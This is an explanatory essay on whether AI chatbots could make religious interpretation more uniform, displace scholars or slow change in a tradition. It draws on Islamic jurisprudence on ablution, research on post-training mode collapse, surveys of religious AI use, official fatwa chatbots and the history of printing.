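# Could AI Interpreters Freeze Religious and Ethical Traditions?

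## What is the worry about AI and religious interpretation?

Many religious traditions guide their members by answering questions one at a time. A Muslim who is unsure whether a loan is lawful can ask a mufti, a scholar of religious law, whose answer is called a fatwa. Jews take such questions to rabbis, who have long collected the written answers, known as responsa, and cited them as precedent. A Catholic may bring a troubled marriage or a bad conscience to a priest, whose counsel mostly goes unrecorded. People now put the same questions to language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The worry is that if enough believers do this, religious interpretation will grow more uniform, local teachers will lose their part in it, and the traditions will develop more slowly.

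Unlike a judge's verdict, a fatwa does not normally bind the person who asked for it. Sunni legal theory generally allows that person to ask a second mufti, and some people did so because they disliked the first answer. Muftis base their answers on the facts in the question and their knowledge of local customs and speech. Some fatwas are only a yes or no. In others, the mufti reasons through a case that no earlier jurist had faced, and jurists collected the notable ones in law books.

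### Why one question can have several right answers

Sunni Islam has four major schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali. Each school (*madhhab*) is an established tradition of legal method and rulings. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026), a test of what language models know about Islam, describes the four as equally valid within the tradition. The schools often agree, but they sometimes differ because the Qur'an and hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did, do not settle every case, and jurists have to reason from them. A qualified jurist's own reasoning from these sources to a ruling is called *ijtihad*. Disagreement between qualified scholars that the tradition accepts as legitimate is called *ikhtilaf*. The computer scientist Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, stresses that Islamic scholarship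 expects such disagreement and often finds it productive, within reasonable bounds.

Muslims disagree, for example, about whether touching one's spouse breaks the state of purity required for prayer. A Muslim enters that state by washing the face, arms and feet and wiping the head, and it lasts until something breaks it. The Qur'an (5:6) lists people who must purify themselves before they pray, including those who have "touched women", and much of the dispute depends on that phrase.

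Shafi'i scholars take the phrase literally. They hold that skin contact breaks purity, with or without desire, unless there is a barrier such as cloth. Darul Iftaa Jordan, the government's fatwa department, sets out their reasoning in *Does touching wife without desire invalidate Wudoo`?*. The verse first deals with the major impurity that follows sex. It then mentions coming from the toilet, which causes a minor impurity, and right after that, touching women. They argue that the touching should therefore be something minor too.

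Hanafi scholars read "touched" as a polite word for intercourse, as it is where the Qur'an has Mary say that no man has touched her. They also cite Muhammad's wife Aisha, who recalled sleeping in front of him while he prayed at night. Each time he bowed to the ground, he would push her feet aside and carry on praying. Hanafis therefore hold that touch does not break purity, but *Lemsü'n-nisâ"nın Abdeste Etkisi Konusundaki Fıkhî Tartışmalar* (Göç, 2008), a Turkish study of the dispute, records an exception. Abu Hanifa, the school's founder, and his pupil Abu Yusuf held that aroused contact between the couple's genitals does break it, because some fluid has almost certainly escaped. A third early Hanafi master held that it does so only if the fluid has actually appeared.

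Maliki and Hanbali scholars take the middle position that touch breaks purity only when it involves desire, but they disagree on details. Göç notes that Malikis, unlike Hanbalis, count touching with desire through thin cloth, and that for Malikis a kiss on the mouth breaks purity whether or not anyone enjoyed it.

The answer a believer gets therefore depends a good deal on whom they ask. In Malaysia, the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office, in *Al-Kafi #1118*, says that a husband who shakes his wife's hand on the way to work has broken his purity and hers. The Indian seminary Darul Uloom Deoband, in *Does touching my wife's breast physically after performing wudu*, says that he has not, unless there is a discharge. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *When a male doctor examines female patients*, prefers the middle view. Believers can't always predict the answer from the school, either. About Islam reproduces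 a ruling from the Permanent Committee for Scholarly Research and Ifta, the official body in mostly Hanbali Saudi Arabia, that touching one's wife never breaks purity, even if the touch is lustful.

### Why a language model tends to give one answer

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a text in many voices. It will tend to continue the opening of a Hanafi manual in Hanafi fashion, and likewise for a Shafi'i one. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers fine-tune the model on example answers they have selected, then adjust it further using data on which of several answers people preferred.

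That last step can greatly narrow the range of answers. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) explains how a slight majority among raters can become a strong preference in the model. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give the Shafi'i or the Hanafi answer on touch, and raters like the Shafi'i one very slightly better, so that it earns 0.1 more reward. In the standard mathematics of this kind of training, the odds of the Shafi'i answer over the Hanafi one are multiplied by *e*^(0.1β), where β measures how freely training lets the model depart from its starting point. The Shafi'i answer then comes up about 73% of the time if β is 10, and more than 99% of the time if β is 50. Almost no user would ever find out that the raters were nearly split.

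Raters also seem to prefer familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that people favour answers to which the base model already gave a high probability, even when the alternatives are just as correct. On religious questions, that preference would favour whichever school has the most text online, though this is a guess.

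Users can ask an AI for another view, but one-sided training may make it worse at giving one. Dierking and colleagues trained three models to favour one side of everyday dilemmas that had two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also got worse at giving the opposite answer when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer it was. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the ability. The experiment was deliberately lopsided and concerned cultural values, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT handles Maliki law. It does suggest that telling an AI which school you follow may be a less reliable remedy than it sounds. That remedy is also available only to people who know that there are schools and which one is theirs.

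The narrowing is a tendency, and it is uneven. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that larger models give less varied output than smaller ones after post-training, but that base models show no such decline, which points to post-training as the cause. But *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tested 13 related models on 15 tasks and found that the same method reduced variety by different amounts depending on the training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* even found cases where the output was more varied than the human answers it should have matched. Newer "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have made gains in mathematics, coding and science, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Those are mostly subjects where somebody can check the result, but nobody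 can check in that way whether Hanafis or Shafi'is have read the verse correctly.

The format of a chatbot's answers matters as well as its training. Ahmad argues that most Islamic chatbots aim to give a single fluent reply, which makes legitimate disagreement look like consensus. They can present a weak hadith, a fabricated one and a respected minority ruling in the same confident tone. Ahmad bases this argument on the products' design and does not test their answers, but many chatbot users will recognise the description.

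The usual technical fix is retrieval, in which a model looks up passages in a chosen library and bases its answer on them. Many Islamic chatbots do this with the Qur'an and hadith. It helps because models working from memory sometimes misquote scripture or make it up, and a citation lets the reader check. Retrieval does less to convey disagreement among scholars. The Jordanian department, for example, has published several English texts on whether touching one's wife invalidates ablution. A copy of its long fatwa on a website that collects such answers covers all four schools, but the version on the department's own site, *Scholars` Differ whether Wudoo` is Invalidated by Touching The Wife or Not* (2011), stops after the Shafi'i and Hanafi views. A short answer from January 2026, *Islamic Ruling on the Ablution of one who Touches his Wife*, gives only the Shafi'i rule, clearly labelled as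 such. A chatbot could cite any of these accurately, and which one it retrieved would determine whether its user learned of four schools, two or one.

### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

The worry bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of interpretations held or taught across a population. To show it, researchers would have to survey what believers hold, or record what mosques and seminaries teach, repeatedly over some years. If chatbots are the cause, variety should fall faster where people use them more. Abdelaal and colleagues wrote 800 questions on which all four options are correct, one per school, so a model with no leaning would pick each school about a quarter of the time. A lopsided result shows a leaning in the model, but it would take a study of Malikis to show whether those who use that model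 end up following Hanbali rulings, which is the practical harm these researchers have in mind. The result also depends on whether researchers measure variety within one country or across the Muslim world. A Malaysian who learns from a chatbot that Hanafis see no problem with touch has added to the variety of views in Malaysia. But if Malaysians, Egyptians and Indians all get the same blended answer, variety across the Muslim world falls even while each country feels more mixed.

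Displacement happens when people ask an AI system questions they would otherwise have taken to a human authority. Large user numbers are weak evidence of this, because someone who asks a chatbot about purity at midnight might otherwise have searched the web, asked a cousin, or let it go. Better evidence would be a drop in the questions reaching fatwa offices as chatbot use rises, or a survey asking people where they would have taken their last question if there had been no chatbot. Ahmad thinks people may be tempted to ask a model instead of consulting a scholar or a book, but also that the tools could end up assisting scholars without fully displacing them.

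Stagnation means that a tradition becomes slower to revise its teaching or extend it to new cases. Evidence for it would come from how soon qualified jurists rule on a new medical procedure or financial product, and how often they later change their minds. The age of an answer is not evidence of stagnation. The four positions on touch are more than a thousand years old, and their survival has nothing to do with AI. Stagnation is the hardest of the claims to test, because a slowdown takes decades and can have many causes other than AI.

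Any one of these could happen without the others. If muftis in ten countries drafted their fatwas with the same model, their answers could converge even though believers still asked muftis. If every school had its own popular chatbot, muftis might lose most of their questioners while the schools stayed as far apart as ever. A tradition could also keep all its inherited disagreements, including its four positions on touch, without adding anything to them.

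A feedback loop could connect the three: AI learns beliefs from people, passes them back to users, and is later trained on what those users say. For example, a popular model might give most people the Shafi'i answer on touch. Some of them would repeat it to their families, post it on forums, or teach it to children. When developers collected new text a few years later to train the next model, the Shafi'i answer would be more common in it, partly because of the earlier model. Nothing in the text would show which repetitions came from that model, so they would count as further evidence of what Muslims believe. Single answers can already spread without AI. In Darul Iftaa Jordan's *Ruling when a Man Shakes Hands with a Non-Mahram Woman* (2023), the questioner complains that a fatwa allowing such handshakes without loss of purity had gone viral, and that people had come to see the practice as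 normal. In the feedback loop, AI would also learn from the answers that had spread and repeat them to users. Researchers have a formal model of this process, whose extreme outcome is lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs is dominant and very hard to change.

### Why some believers want one answer

Not everyone would call uniformity a loss. The person who wrote to the Malaysian office about a husband's handshake had heard that it did no harm and wanted to know if that was true. The office replied with the final opinion of the Shafi'i school, the one "practised in our country". Darul Iftaa Jordan goes through all four schools, prays that God reward the scholars, and then adopts the Shafi'i rule as the safest. Offices like these might well welcome a chatbot that gives everyone the same vetted ruling. The fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates already runs a similar chatbot, which,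 by Ahmad's account, answers common questions from a fixed official body of texts. For a believer with no scholar nearby, one dependable answer is very valuable, and certainly better than a fluent one that contains an invented hadith. Scholars can also encourage uniform practice more gently. Faraz Rabbani, following the Hanafi school, writes that touching one's spouse does not break purity, but he recommends washing again anyway because scholars differ. Anyone who follows that advice can satisfy all four schools on this point without deciding which is right.

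But institutions that prefer one answer sometimes need another. In *Al-Kafi #1602*, the same Malaysian office heard from someone whose father could no longer move his hands and whose mother washed him for prayer. Under the usual rule, her touch invalidates the washing as she does it. The office declared his purification valid, relying on a minority opinion within the Shafi'i school and on the Hanafi reading of the verse. It attached conditions, such as there being no son or brother to do the washing, so that nobody would take the case as licence to mix schools at will. IslamQA carries a similar answer to a man whose wife grew angry when he kept away from her to stay pure. The scholar's own school had no dispensation, so the scholar pointed him to Abu Hanifa's. Both answers relied on a ruling that the person answering would not ordinarily teach, and that was available because other jurists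 had gone on teaching it.

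## Who asks AI for religious and moral guidance, and who runs the systems?

Surveys and company records show that many people now ask AI religious questions, but offer much less evidence about whether those people would otherwise have gone to a human authority.

### How many people ask

In November 2025 Barna, a firm that polls Americans about religion, surveyed 1,514 US adults online about AI and faith. A month later it surveyed 442 Protestant pastors. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30% of the adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is just as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Practising Christians were slightly more likely to agree, at 34%, although 60% of them disagreed. Among Millennials, 44% agreed.

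That question is a poor measure of trust in AI, because someone who trusts neither pastors nor chatbots can agree that the two are equally trustworthy, and many American adults have no pastor. Barna also asked, more usefully, how far people would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually. Of the practising Christians, 48% said completely or somewhat, compared with 12% of the pastors.

Small differences in these results don't mean much. Barna gives margins of error of 2.0 points for the adults and 2.8 for the pastors, but the conventional margins for random samples of those sizes would be about 2.5 and 4.7. Barna also filled quotas instead of sampling at random, and its research partner, Gloo, sells technology to churches.

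Fewer people ask AI for spiritual guidance than say they would trust its answer. Barna found that only about a third of practising Christians had turned to AI for spiritual guidance or a question about the Bible in the past month. Such requests were much less common than everyday uses like looking something up or improving a piece of writing. The figure also combines very different requests, such as asking what Paul wrote to the Corinthians and asking whether to leave a husband.

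Even so, a third is a large share, given that Pew Research Center (2026) found that only about half of US adults use AI chatbots for any purpose and roughly a quarter use them daily. Pew surveyed 5,119 people in February 2026 for its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). The share may be this high partly because practising Christians use AI more than most people. In Barna's survey, 44% of them used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all adults. About four in ten also told Barna that AI had helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth.

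Company records show what people type, without relying on their memory. *It's About Time* (2025), a study of Microsoft's assistant Copilot, drew on 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025. Work dominated on desktop computers, while people on their phones at night turned more to philosophy, health and wellness. Microsoft's own summary of the study adds that "Religion and Philosophy" rose in the topic rankings in the early hours of the morning. A higher rank doesn't necessarily mean more conversations, since questions about spreadsheets and travel drop off when people go to bed. The category could also include schoolwork, such as an essay on Kant, as well as requests for guidance.

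Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied a narrower category, conversations in which people wanted to know what they personally should do. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and used a classifier to identify this category. About 6% of the roughly 639,000 remaining conversations qualified. Spirituality was one of several subjects within that 6%, so personal spiritual guidance made up a smaller share. The 6% is a rough upper limit for Claude, though the count would normally exclude a question such as what the Talmud teaches about lending.

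None of these figures measures displacement, because none shows where people would have gone without AI. A third of practising Christians want their own pastor's guidance on AI, so they evidently still see the pastor as someone to ask. But Barna also writes that questions about scripture, relationships and personal struggles often come up with AI before they reach a pastor, though it gives no figure. AI has displaced the pastor if people stop at the chatbot's answer, but has only added a step if they later take the question to the pastor. Among practising Christians, 72% worry about AI replacing pastors or other spiritual leaders, compared with 63% of pastors.

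These numbers describe one country and mostly one religion, so they are a weak guide to how often a Muslim in Jakarta or a Jew in Jerusalem asks a chatbot for religious or moral guidance, let alone what they do with the answer.

### Information or a ruling?

During 2026, religious officials in Egypt and Indonesia accepted the use of AI to provide religious information but rejected its use for guidance that resembles a ruling. For example, a chatbot provides information when it explains how the Shafi'i and Hanafi schools differ on whether touch requires a person to wash again before prayer, but telling a particular man that he may pray without washing again is much closer to a ruling.

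Vetogate's *عالم أزهري يحذر من خطورة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الإفتاء* (2026) reports on a July television appearance by Mustafa Abdel Karim, who sits on a senior advisory committee to Egypt's Grand Mufti. He welcomed tools like ChatGPT as research aids but warned that they sometimes attribute to scholars things the scholars never said. He also argued that even a system that reported every jurist correctly would be unfit to choose between them, because the choice depends on the circumstances of the person asking, and two people who ask the same question can properly receive different fatwas.

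In Indonesia the objection is more about how a scholar acquires the right to teach. Republika's *Kemenag* (2026) reports that Muchlis M. Hanafi, a director at the religion ministry, told graduates of an Islamic boarding school in June that AI can find a verse, a hadith or a scholar's opinion in seconds. But he said it has no teacher, no moral responsibility and no *sanad*, the chain of teachers through which a scholar received the knowledge. In July, Muchlis told Republika that AI appeals to young people because it is quick and always available, but that it should not become their main reference on religion. *Ustadz AI tidak Bisa Menjadi Rujukan Agama* (Layli, 2026), a reader's post on the newspaper's blog site, relays the rule that anything needing a fatwa should still go to scholars and religious institutions. Also in July, the Indonesian Ulema Council, a national body of Muslim scholars,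 declared a "digital jihad" and warned against learning religion from AI without a teacher, according to *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026).

In July, the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates told the public to get rulings only from the country's official fatwa institutions, and warned against websites, social media, anonymous accounts and unlicensed individuals. Ata reports in *UAE urges public to seek fatwas only from official authorities* that the council gave a political reason as well as a religious one, saying that official fatwas help to protect society and the country. The report does not mention AI. A general chatbot would presumably count as an unofficial source, but the council's own chatbot would not. The council is therefore concerned with who runs a service, whereas Abdel Karim and Muchlis doubt that any machine can do a mufti's job.

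All these officials belong to institutions that would lose influence if believers stopped asking them, so their warnings should be treated with some care, though that doesn't make them wrong. The distinction between information and rulings is sensible but hard to maintain in practice. A man who reads that Hanafis don't require washing after touch, and then prays without washing, has turned the information into a ruling for himself, and a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen won't necessarily prevent this.

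### What kinds of system people can ask

Many people ask for religious and moral guidance from the general assistants they already use for other things. Developers have also built many religious chatbots. Ahmad compares 17 systems used by Muslims and sorts the field along five axes.

| Axis | What it describes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Whether a state, a company or a grassroots project runs the system | HUMAIN Chat (Saudi state-backed), Ask AiDeen (commercial), Ansari Chat (open-source) |
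| Scope | Which texts or subjects it covers | QuranGPT (the Qur'an), HadithGPT (about 40,000 hadith), SheikhGPT (a wide range of topics) |
| Authority posture | Whether it offers its answers as education or as something like a fatwa | ChatILM (explanations, not fatwas), Ask AiDeen (fatwa-style guidance) |
| Technical grounding | Whether it uses retrieval, extra training on religious texts, or an outside model that users know little about | Ansari Chat (retrieval), MyQuran.online (built on OpenAI's GPT) |
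| Sectarian encoding | Which branch or movement of Islam it follows | WisQu (Shia), most of the others (Sunni) |

Islamic AI systems differ in what they disclose. Ask AiDeen, part of the popular Muslim Pro app, cites the Qur'an and hadith but does not disclose which model writes its answers. Users can therefore check a quotation but cannot find out why the system chose that passage over another. Ansari Chat has published the code for both its user interface and the part that produces its answers, and according to Ahmad's comparison, it offers several scholarly views. IslamicGPT and Maarifa AI disclose no sources.

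The governance axis can also leave out a second organisation that influences an app's answers. MyQuran.online confines itself to the Qur'an but runs on a general-purpose OpenAI model. The app's makers choose the text, and OpenAI's training affects how the model explains it. Two apps with different names could easily share the same model.

Developers have built comparable systems for other religions. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, answers from a library of Catholic Church documents. Virtual Havruta, an experimental study partner for Jewish texts, retrieves passages from Sefaria, a non-profit online library. Both resemble the Islamic systems that rely on retrieval. Several Indian chatbots based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, answer in the voice of the god Krishna, which goes much further on authority posture than anything in Ahmad's table.

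### Services run by states and religious bodies

In 2019, Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched "Virtual Ifta", a chat service that answered a fixed set of common questions. Scholars can check every answer in such a service before the public sees it, so it should be much less likely than a general chatbot to invent a hadith. But everyone who asks a given question gets the same ruling, and someone with an unusual problem still needs a mufti. According to Ahmad, the department and the national fatwa council have since expanded their chatbot fatwas, alongside services by website, app, WhatsApp and text message.

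Saudi authorities have put mobile "fatwa robots" inside the Grand Mosque complex in Mecca. The robots offer guidance in several languages and can connect a pilgrim to a human scholar by video. Ahmad describes this as a hybrid of automation and clerical oversight, but it may only partly address the fear that AI will displace scholars. For example, a Malaysian pilgrim who brushes against a woman in the crowd may want to know if he must wash again before he prays. His own mufti's office, following the Shafi'i school, would tell him to wash. A scholar on the robot's screen might well follow the Saudi committee that holds that touch does not break purity. That scholar would be qualified, but would not be responsible for the pilgrim's community or know what it practises.

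People can also get quick rulings from strangers without AI. In 2017 Al-Azhar, Egypt's major centre of Sunni learning, tried out staffed "fatwa kiosks" in Cairo, where passers-by could get guidance on the spot.

Muhammadiyah, one of the largest Muslim organisations in Indonesia, launched its own assistant, ChatHPT, on 5 November 2026 at a national congress in Surabaya. Muhammadiyah is neither a state nor a company, and it isn't quite what Ahmad means by a grassroots project. HPT stands for the organisation's Compilation of Tarjih Decisions. *Tarjih* means weighing competing opinions to find the strongest, which a council of Muhammadiyah scholars does. In Antara News' *Muhammadiyah launches ChatHPT at 33rd Tarjih National Congress* (2026), the organisation's chairman, Haedar Nashir, says that anyone who wants to learn Muhammadiyah's decisions and views can simply open the platform, and he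 hopes it will guide Generations Z and Alpha in particular.

The status of ChatHPT's answers is confusing. *Gak Kalah Canggih! Muhammadiyah Rilis ChatHPT* (Sumiyati, 2026) introduces it as a chatbot that can answer religious questions using official fatwas. Berita Harian's *ChatHPT Muhammadiyah* (2026) cautions that the answers may not be regarded as official fatwas. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a system can draw on approved documents and still summarise them badly or apply them to the wrong case. But some teenagers who use it will probably confuse its answers with the fatwas.

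ChatHPT could lead Muhammadiyah's members to hear more similar guidance while keeping the organisation distinct from other Indonesian Muslims. There is no sign so far that it has slowed the scholars' work. The congress where it appeared also discussed religious law for the elderly, food sovereignty, and new treatises on faith and morals. The longer-term effect may depend on whether members keep bringing the council questions that its existing decisions do not cover.

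### Does authority pass to whoever distributes the answers?

In an opinion piece for Middle East Forum, *Who Controls the Fatwa in the AI Age?*, Mohammad Taha Ali, a postgraduate student in New Delhi, argues that these arrangements matter more than the accuracy of any single answer. Scholars can persuade only the believers who come across their work. Once believers get their answers through a chatbot, whoever runs it can influence which opinions they see first and which they don't see. Ali calls this "infrastructure authority", meaning power over access to religious knowledge rather than over its interpretation. A technology company could have it without claiming any religious expertise. Ali concludes that transnational corporations are replacing states as the main regulators, because software crosses borders more easily than clerics do.

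The official services do not fit that conclusion very well, because in Dubai, at the Grand Mosque and in Muhammadiyah, the institution that distributes the answers also issues the rulings or oversees the scholars who do. Authority has not obviously moved to engineers in any of these places. A state or religious association has gained another channel for the authority it already had. That channel may be more uniform, because a chatbot drawing on a fixed body of texts will not depart from the official line as an independent-minded local mufti might. In Ali's own examples, too, Saudi and Qatari religious services have adopted AI while keeping scholars in charge of the guidance.

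But an official service controls only its own answers. An Emirati who dislikes the council's answer, or never thinks to ask the council, can use a general chatbot instead. The council's warning about unofficial sources suggests that it doesn't assume the public will rely on it alone.

Ali's argument works better for commercial apps. Someone may install Muslim Pro for its prayer times and start using Ask AiDeen because it is already there, without ever judging its religious competence. The default answer then matters a great deal, and the user has little chance of knowing who chose it.

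General assistants differ in that possibly nobody made the choice. If post-training had amplified raters' slight preference for one school's answer on touch, the company would have enormous influence over a question of ritual law without having noticed that the question existed. "Control" may be the wrong word, since a government that appoints a mufti knows that it has done so, and believers know whom to complain to.

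Influence also differs from authority in the ordinary sense. Ahmad uses "algorithmic religious authority" to mean the legitimacy that people see in a system that gives religious guidance. Barna's question about AI and pastors comes fairly close to measuring that. Infrastructure authority doesn't require users to see the system as legitimate. A user might regard ChatGPT as just a search engine and the Shafi'i school as the real authority, yet still follow whichever Shafi'i opinion ChatGPT mentioned first. A researcher could test for this by changing a chatbot's default answer for some users and seeing whether their practice changed. Ali's essay has no evidence of that kind.

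Fatwas were moving away from local scholars before chatbots arrived. Atallah (2026) notes in *Digital Mediation and Fatwa Authority in Contemporary Islam* that newspapers were carrying fatwas in the 1970s, and that by the 1990s Muslims could watch scholars on television. On live call-in programmes, qualified scholars answered viewers they had never met. Religious institutions largely remained gatekeepers through these changes. Atallah argues that digital platforms differ because ranking systems and audience reactions now help decide, alongside scholarly training, who counts as an authority. This argument is conceptual and does not draw on interviews or surveys. The earlier history still matters for any estimate of how far chatbots displace local imams. A Muslim who asks a chatbot today may have taken the last question to a website or a television mufti, and may have stopped asking the local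 imam twenty years ago.

The distributor can also influence people who never ask a chatbot anything. In Barna's research, 41% of pastors reported using AI to prepare for Bible study. A churchgoer who takes every question to one of these pastors may still hear a language model's interpretation from someone they already trust.

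## Did printing make religious interpretation more uniform?

On the whole, printing did not make religious interpretation more uniform. It changed where believers found answers and gave large numbers of people near-identical copies of scripture and religious law. Some texts became much more uniform, but people went on disagreeing about what they meant, often more than before. Printing is the precedent people most often bring up when they argue about AI and religion. If it had led people to the same interpretation, that would be a good reason to expect the same of AI.

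### Did the press itself fix texts?

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for the power of print in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). A scribe who copies a book makes mistakes, and the next scribe copies those and adds more, so the text drifts. A printer can make hundreds of copies from one setting of type. Eisenstein called the result typographical fixity. Part of the evidence was the errata list, since a published list of a book's mistakes is of little use unless most copies contain them.

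In a passage reproduced in Working Library's *Typographical fixity*, Eisenstein calls the fixity of printed texts "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning". Scholars could correct and refine a published map or chart because they all had the same version. If that is right, a fixed text can protect a tradition against stagnation.

Adrian Johns attacked this account in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). In Peter Stallybrass's summary, Johns held that printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts. Early printers pirated, abridged and plagiarised each other's work. The Times Higher Education review *Printing practice done by the book* explains that Johns rejected the idea that print was inherently fixed. Readers could trust a printed page only if someone, such as a guild, a licensing official or a printer with a reputation to lose, had made it trustworthy.

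A famous misprint illustrates both views. In 1631 the king's printers in London published a Bible that left "not" out of the commandment against adultery. The press reproduced the mistake exactly, reportedly in about a thousand copies. The authorities had to notice it, fine the printers and recall the copies.

### How one Qur'an became standard

Muslims recite the Qur'an in several accepted "readings", which differ in pronunciation, vowels and occasionally a word. Most now follow the reading that Hafs passed on from his teacher Asim. In the opening chapter, they call God the "owner" of the Day of Judgement, while Muslims who follow the reading of Warsh, common in north-west Africa, call him its "king".

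In 1924 a committee appointed by the Egyptian government published an edition of the Quran that followed the Hafs reading. According to Jadou Jibril, the committee only wanted a unified text for religious education in Egypt, but its edition is usually credited with spreading Hafs across the Muslim world. QuranTalk Blog's *Notes from the Second Canonization of the Quran* (2024) quotes the scholar Shady Nasser, who writes that Hafs was already spreading under the Ottomans, but that it became overwhelmingly dominant because al-Azhar adopted it in this edition. The blog no-stan (2026) calls the edition's role in spreading Hafs a legend, and instead credits earlier rulers, including the Mamluks, Ottomans and Safavids, who favoured Hafs because it is closest to ordinary Arabic.

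The edition's early history gives the sceptics some support. IFAO's *Catalogue des publications* says the edition went largely unnoticed when it came out. At a conference summarised in IDEO's *The Cairo Edition of the Qurʾān 1924* (2021), Ali Akbar reported that Indonesians rarely used it. Necmettin Gökkır described a mixed reception in Turkey, where the authorities already had their own printed Qur'an and suspected Egypt of challenging their religious leadership.

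The Cairo edition had more influence through a successor. Saudi Arabia opened a huge Qur'an printing complex in Medina in the 1980s, and *Challenging the Cairo Edition* (Bruckmayr 2024) traces how its "Medina Qur'an" came to rival or overshadow the Cairo one. The spelling differs from that of the revised 1952 Cairo edition in only three minor places. By 2019 the complex had produced about 317 million copies of the Medina Qur'an and translations based on it. It gives more than 1.8 million copies a year to foreign pilgrims, and international charities distribute others abroad. No one else may print the Qur'an in Saudi Arabia.

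Printing came to Egypt about a century before the 1924 edition, and even that edition did not immediately give Arab countries a common standard. Establishing one took a government committee and later a kingdom with a very large printing budget, which fits Johns's account better than Eisenstein's.

The standard text did not settle what the Qur'an means, as the verse about touch from the first section shows. Two of the seven best-known early reciters have a verb there that simply means "touched". Asim and the others have a longer form that can suggest mutual contact, which jurists have cited as evidence that the verse refers to sex. The spread of the Hafs version therefore put the wording more favourable to the Hanafis into most of the world's Qur'ans. Shafi'is in Malaysia and Hanafis in Turkey now read the same word, but the Shafi'is still wash again after touching their spouses and the Hanafis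 don't.

Bruckmayr similarly points out that the Arabic text of the Medina Qur'an cannot by itself spread Salafism, a movement that seeks to restore the beliefs of the earliest Muslims and condemns practices such as praying to saints at their graves. Writers often describe this edition as a tool for spreading the movement. Its Saudi publishers seem to have understood that the text was not enough, since they also issued a short commentary designed to fit in its margins and guide translators. Even so, Bruckmayr thinks it too simple to call all their translations Salafi.

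Standardisation may still have changed how Muslims think about the other readings. Nasser argues that scholars and ordinary believers now look at the Qur'an through Hafs and treat other readings as deviations from it. A chatbot's default answer could easily make a minority ruling look like a deviation too. But Grodzki notes in *Between the Lines of the Ḥafṣ and Warš Readings of the Qur'an* that the tradition to which Warsh belongs has survived in print in north-west and west Africa. The Medina complex, which did most to spread Hafs, now publishes eight versions, including Warsh, and so has made other readings much easier to buy.

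### Printing the disagreement

Printers of the Talmud standardised the layout of its arguments as well as its words. The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic discussion, is full of disputes. In the early 1520s Daniel Bomberg, a Christian printer in Venice, published the first complete edition of the Babylonian Talmud. Each page has the Talmud in the middle, with the commentary of Rashi, an eleventh-century French scholar, on one side. On the other are the Tosafot, notes by later scholars, including Rashi's grandsons, who frequently argue that Rashi was wrong. Later printers kept this arrangement and Bomberg's page numbers, so students in different countries can find the same argument on the same page.

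Joseph Karo's code of Jewish law, the *Shulhan Arukh* ("set table"), published in Venice in 1565, could have made Jewish practice more uniform. It gave short rulings, usually following the majority of three earlier authorities, and leaned towards the practice of Sephardic Jews, whose traditions came from Spain. A Jew in Poland who obeyed it would have had to give up many local customs.

Moses Isserles, a rabbi in Kraków, responded with a set of glosses called the "tablecloth". They record where Ashkenazic Jews, those of central and eastern Europe, follow a different rule. From about 1570, printers inserted them into Karo's text in a different typeface. For example, Karo allows cooked rice and beans at Passover, and Isserles says right afterward that Ashkenazic custom forbids them. Anyone who looks up Karo's ruling in a standard edition will also find the dissent, even if they didn't know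 to look for it.

The page kept two traditions separate, but it may also have made each more uniform. A Polish town with an unusual custom now had to compare it with Isserles's rulings. Shalom Shakhna, Isserles's teacher, saw a similar danger and refused to write a code. His son recalled him saying that judges would then rule only as he had written, when they should go by the case in front of them. Mustafa Abdel Karim, the adviser to Egypt's Grand Mufti, raised much the same objection to AI in 2026.

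### Why the Reformation multiplied interpretations

In sixteenth-century Europe, print helped break up an existing religious authority. In *Technology and Religious Change*, Robinson (1993) calls Lutheranism "the child of the printed book". Printers sold Martin Luther's pamphlets and German Bible to people who had depended on priests to tell them what scripture said. Luther thought scripture was clear enough for ordinary Christians to understand.

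Other reformers found the Bible equally clear but disagreed with Luther about what it meant. In 1529 Luther met Huldrych Zwingli, the reformer of Zurich, at Marburg. They agreed on fourteen of the fifteen articles they discussed, but not on the last, which concerned Jesus's words "This is my body". Luther held that the body of Christ was really present in the bread of communion, while Zwingli took "is" to mean "signifies". Neither doubted the wording, so a more accurate edition would not have resolved their disagreement. Their followers formed separate churches.

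The press did not cause all this by itself. Dissenters in England and Bohemia had defied Rome before Gutenberg printed anything. The Catholic Church also used the press to publish its own teaching, and it restricted other teaching through a list of banned books and a system of licences. Luther's short catechism taught children set answers to set questions, so a Lutheran village could become more uniform while Europe as a whole became more divided. Eisenstein, whom Robinson quotes, thought print pushed Christianity in "two quite opposite directions", towards critical study of the Bible and towards rigid fundamentalism.

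### Did the Ottomans ban printing?

Muslims adopted print much later than Christians did. A popular but doubtful explanation is that the Ottoman sultans banned it for more than two centuries. Such a ban would make the Ottoman Empire look like a natural experiment in which clerics and rulers kept out an information technology and religious thought did not change.

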